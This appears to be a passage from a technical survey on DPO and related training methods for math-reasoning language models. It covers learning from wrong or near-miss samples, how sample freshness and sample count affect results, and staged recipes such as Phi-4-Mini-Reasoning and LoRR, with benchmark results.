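Training on wrong samples can succeed because lowering the total probability of wrong solutions raises that of correct ones. The two probabilities add up to one, so with unlimited fresh samples, minimizing the first would give the same step as maximizing the second. The observed differences between the two objectives must come from practical details, above all from having only eight samples per problem. Raising the probability of a few correct samples makes the model write those solutions more often, so training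 reinforces them again. Lowering the probability of a wrong sample instead spreads that probability over the alternatives, in proportion to their current probabilities.

This also explains why the approach needs a capable starting model, a condition that Zhu and colleagues acknowledge. If the alternatives are mostly wrong too, the probability goes to other mistakes. Their best overall setting gives correct samples a tenth of the normal weight, whereas a likelihood term increases the weight on them. This is a further reason to doubt that the term is necessary for strong models trained on fresh samples.

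Wang and colleagues find that in PPO and GRPO, the push against wrong samples mostly offsets the push toward the model's eventual answers and doesn't steer the model toward particular answers. They see this as a way to sustain exploration.

A model can even improve by imitating wrong solutions. *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025) used SFT to train a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model only on long solutions with wrong final answers. The model improved substantially, though it scored 5 to 10% lower than one trained on correct solutions. Long solutions contain many useful steps, including attempts to check and revise the reasoning, even when the final answer is wrong.

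### Which samples make good pairs

Freshness is only one aspect of sample quality. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* shows in a simplified model that the training signal is stronger when good responses are more frequent. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) shows that, for fixed preference probabilities and a fixed reference model, DPO has a single optimum for each sampling distribution that can produce every response.

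Several researchers favor near misses as rejected responses. In *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, Hamdan and Yuret (2025) found that, on multiple-choice questions, plausible wrong answers had more influence than obviously wrong ones. Training only on correct answers did little to make the plausible mistakes less likely. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) trains a model to write convincing solutions with wrong answers. In one example, a reward model scored such a solution at 3.34, the correct one at 3.21 and an ordinary wrong sample at −3.13.

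Near misses are the most informative rejected responses, but also the riskiest, because they share the most text with correct solutions. Deng and colleagues saw the weakest gains for correct solutions when this overlap was greatest. Comparing single steps or weakening the penalty on shared tokens lets training use near misses without penalizing their correct parts.

The newest samples are not always the best either. In *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model reached 51.2% on MATH with a mixture of samples and 49.5% with samples from the current model only. Going from 6 to 12 samples per problem raised accuracy from 49.2% to 51.2%, but 30 samples brought no further gain. Rao and colleagues found that extra samples slightly lowered accuracy, so the best number probably depends on the model and the problems.

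### DPO in recent training recipes

Some developers use DPO as an intermediate stage. *Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft trained a 3.8-billion-parameter model in four stages. The first two were SFT on correct solutions, mostly from the much larger DeepSeek-R1. The third was plain DPO, in which the rejected responses were wrong solutions left over from collecting the SFT data. The fourth was reinforcement learning with an answer check.

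| After stage | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-Mini | 10.0 | 71.8 | 36.9 |
| SFT on a large dataset | 30.0 | 82.9 | 42.6 |
| SFT on a selected subset | 43.3 | 89.3 | 48.3 |
| DPO | 50.0 | 93.6 | 49.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 57.5 | 94.6 | 52.0 |

*Accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs.*

DPO added 4.3 points on MATH-500 in a single pass through the pairs, without a likelihood term or fresh samples. Two long stages of SFT had already trained the model on this kind of solution, so the result is consistent with the underfitting explanation. Reinforcement learning then added more on AIME and GPQA than on MATH-500, where there was little room left for improvement. Xu and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning without the DPO stage, so the table doesn't show whether it could have reached the same scores alone.

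The DPO stage was also simpler to run than reinforcement learning, where correct solutions to the same problem could range from 12,000 to 20,000 tokens. This variation made GRPO unstable, and some hard problems needed 128 samples to get one correct solution. The developers selected prompts with more uniform response lengths, balanced the number of right and wrong samples, and gradually lowered the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 0.6.

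Iterative DPO can also be a less compute-intensive substitute for reinforcement learning. Lanchantin and colleagues used 32 H200 processors for training and another eight for sampling, whereas LoRR, the method in *Sample-efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay*, ran on a single A100. LoRR goes through each batch of problems three times, and each time it partly resets the model toward its original parameters to limit overfitting. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 34.4% to 42.1% after the first round, 46.2% after the second and 47.8% after the third.

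LoRR's final average was slightly higher than those of Qwen2.5-7B-DPO-VP, another DPO version of the model, and Simple-RL, a version trained with reinforcement learning. This does not show that DPO is better, because almost all of LoRR's 2.1-point lead over Simple-RL comes from solving three more of the 30 AIME problems. Simple-RL scored highest of the three on MATH-500, with 77.8% against 76.0% for DPO-VP and 75.6% for LoRR, and it also led on OlympiadBench.
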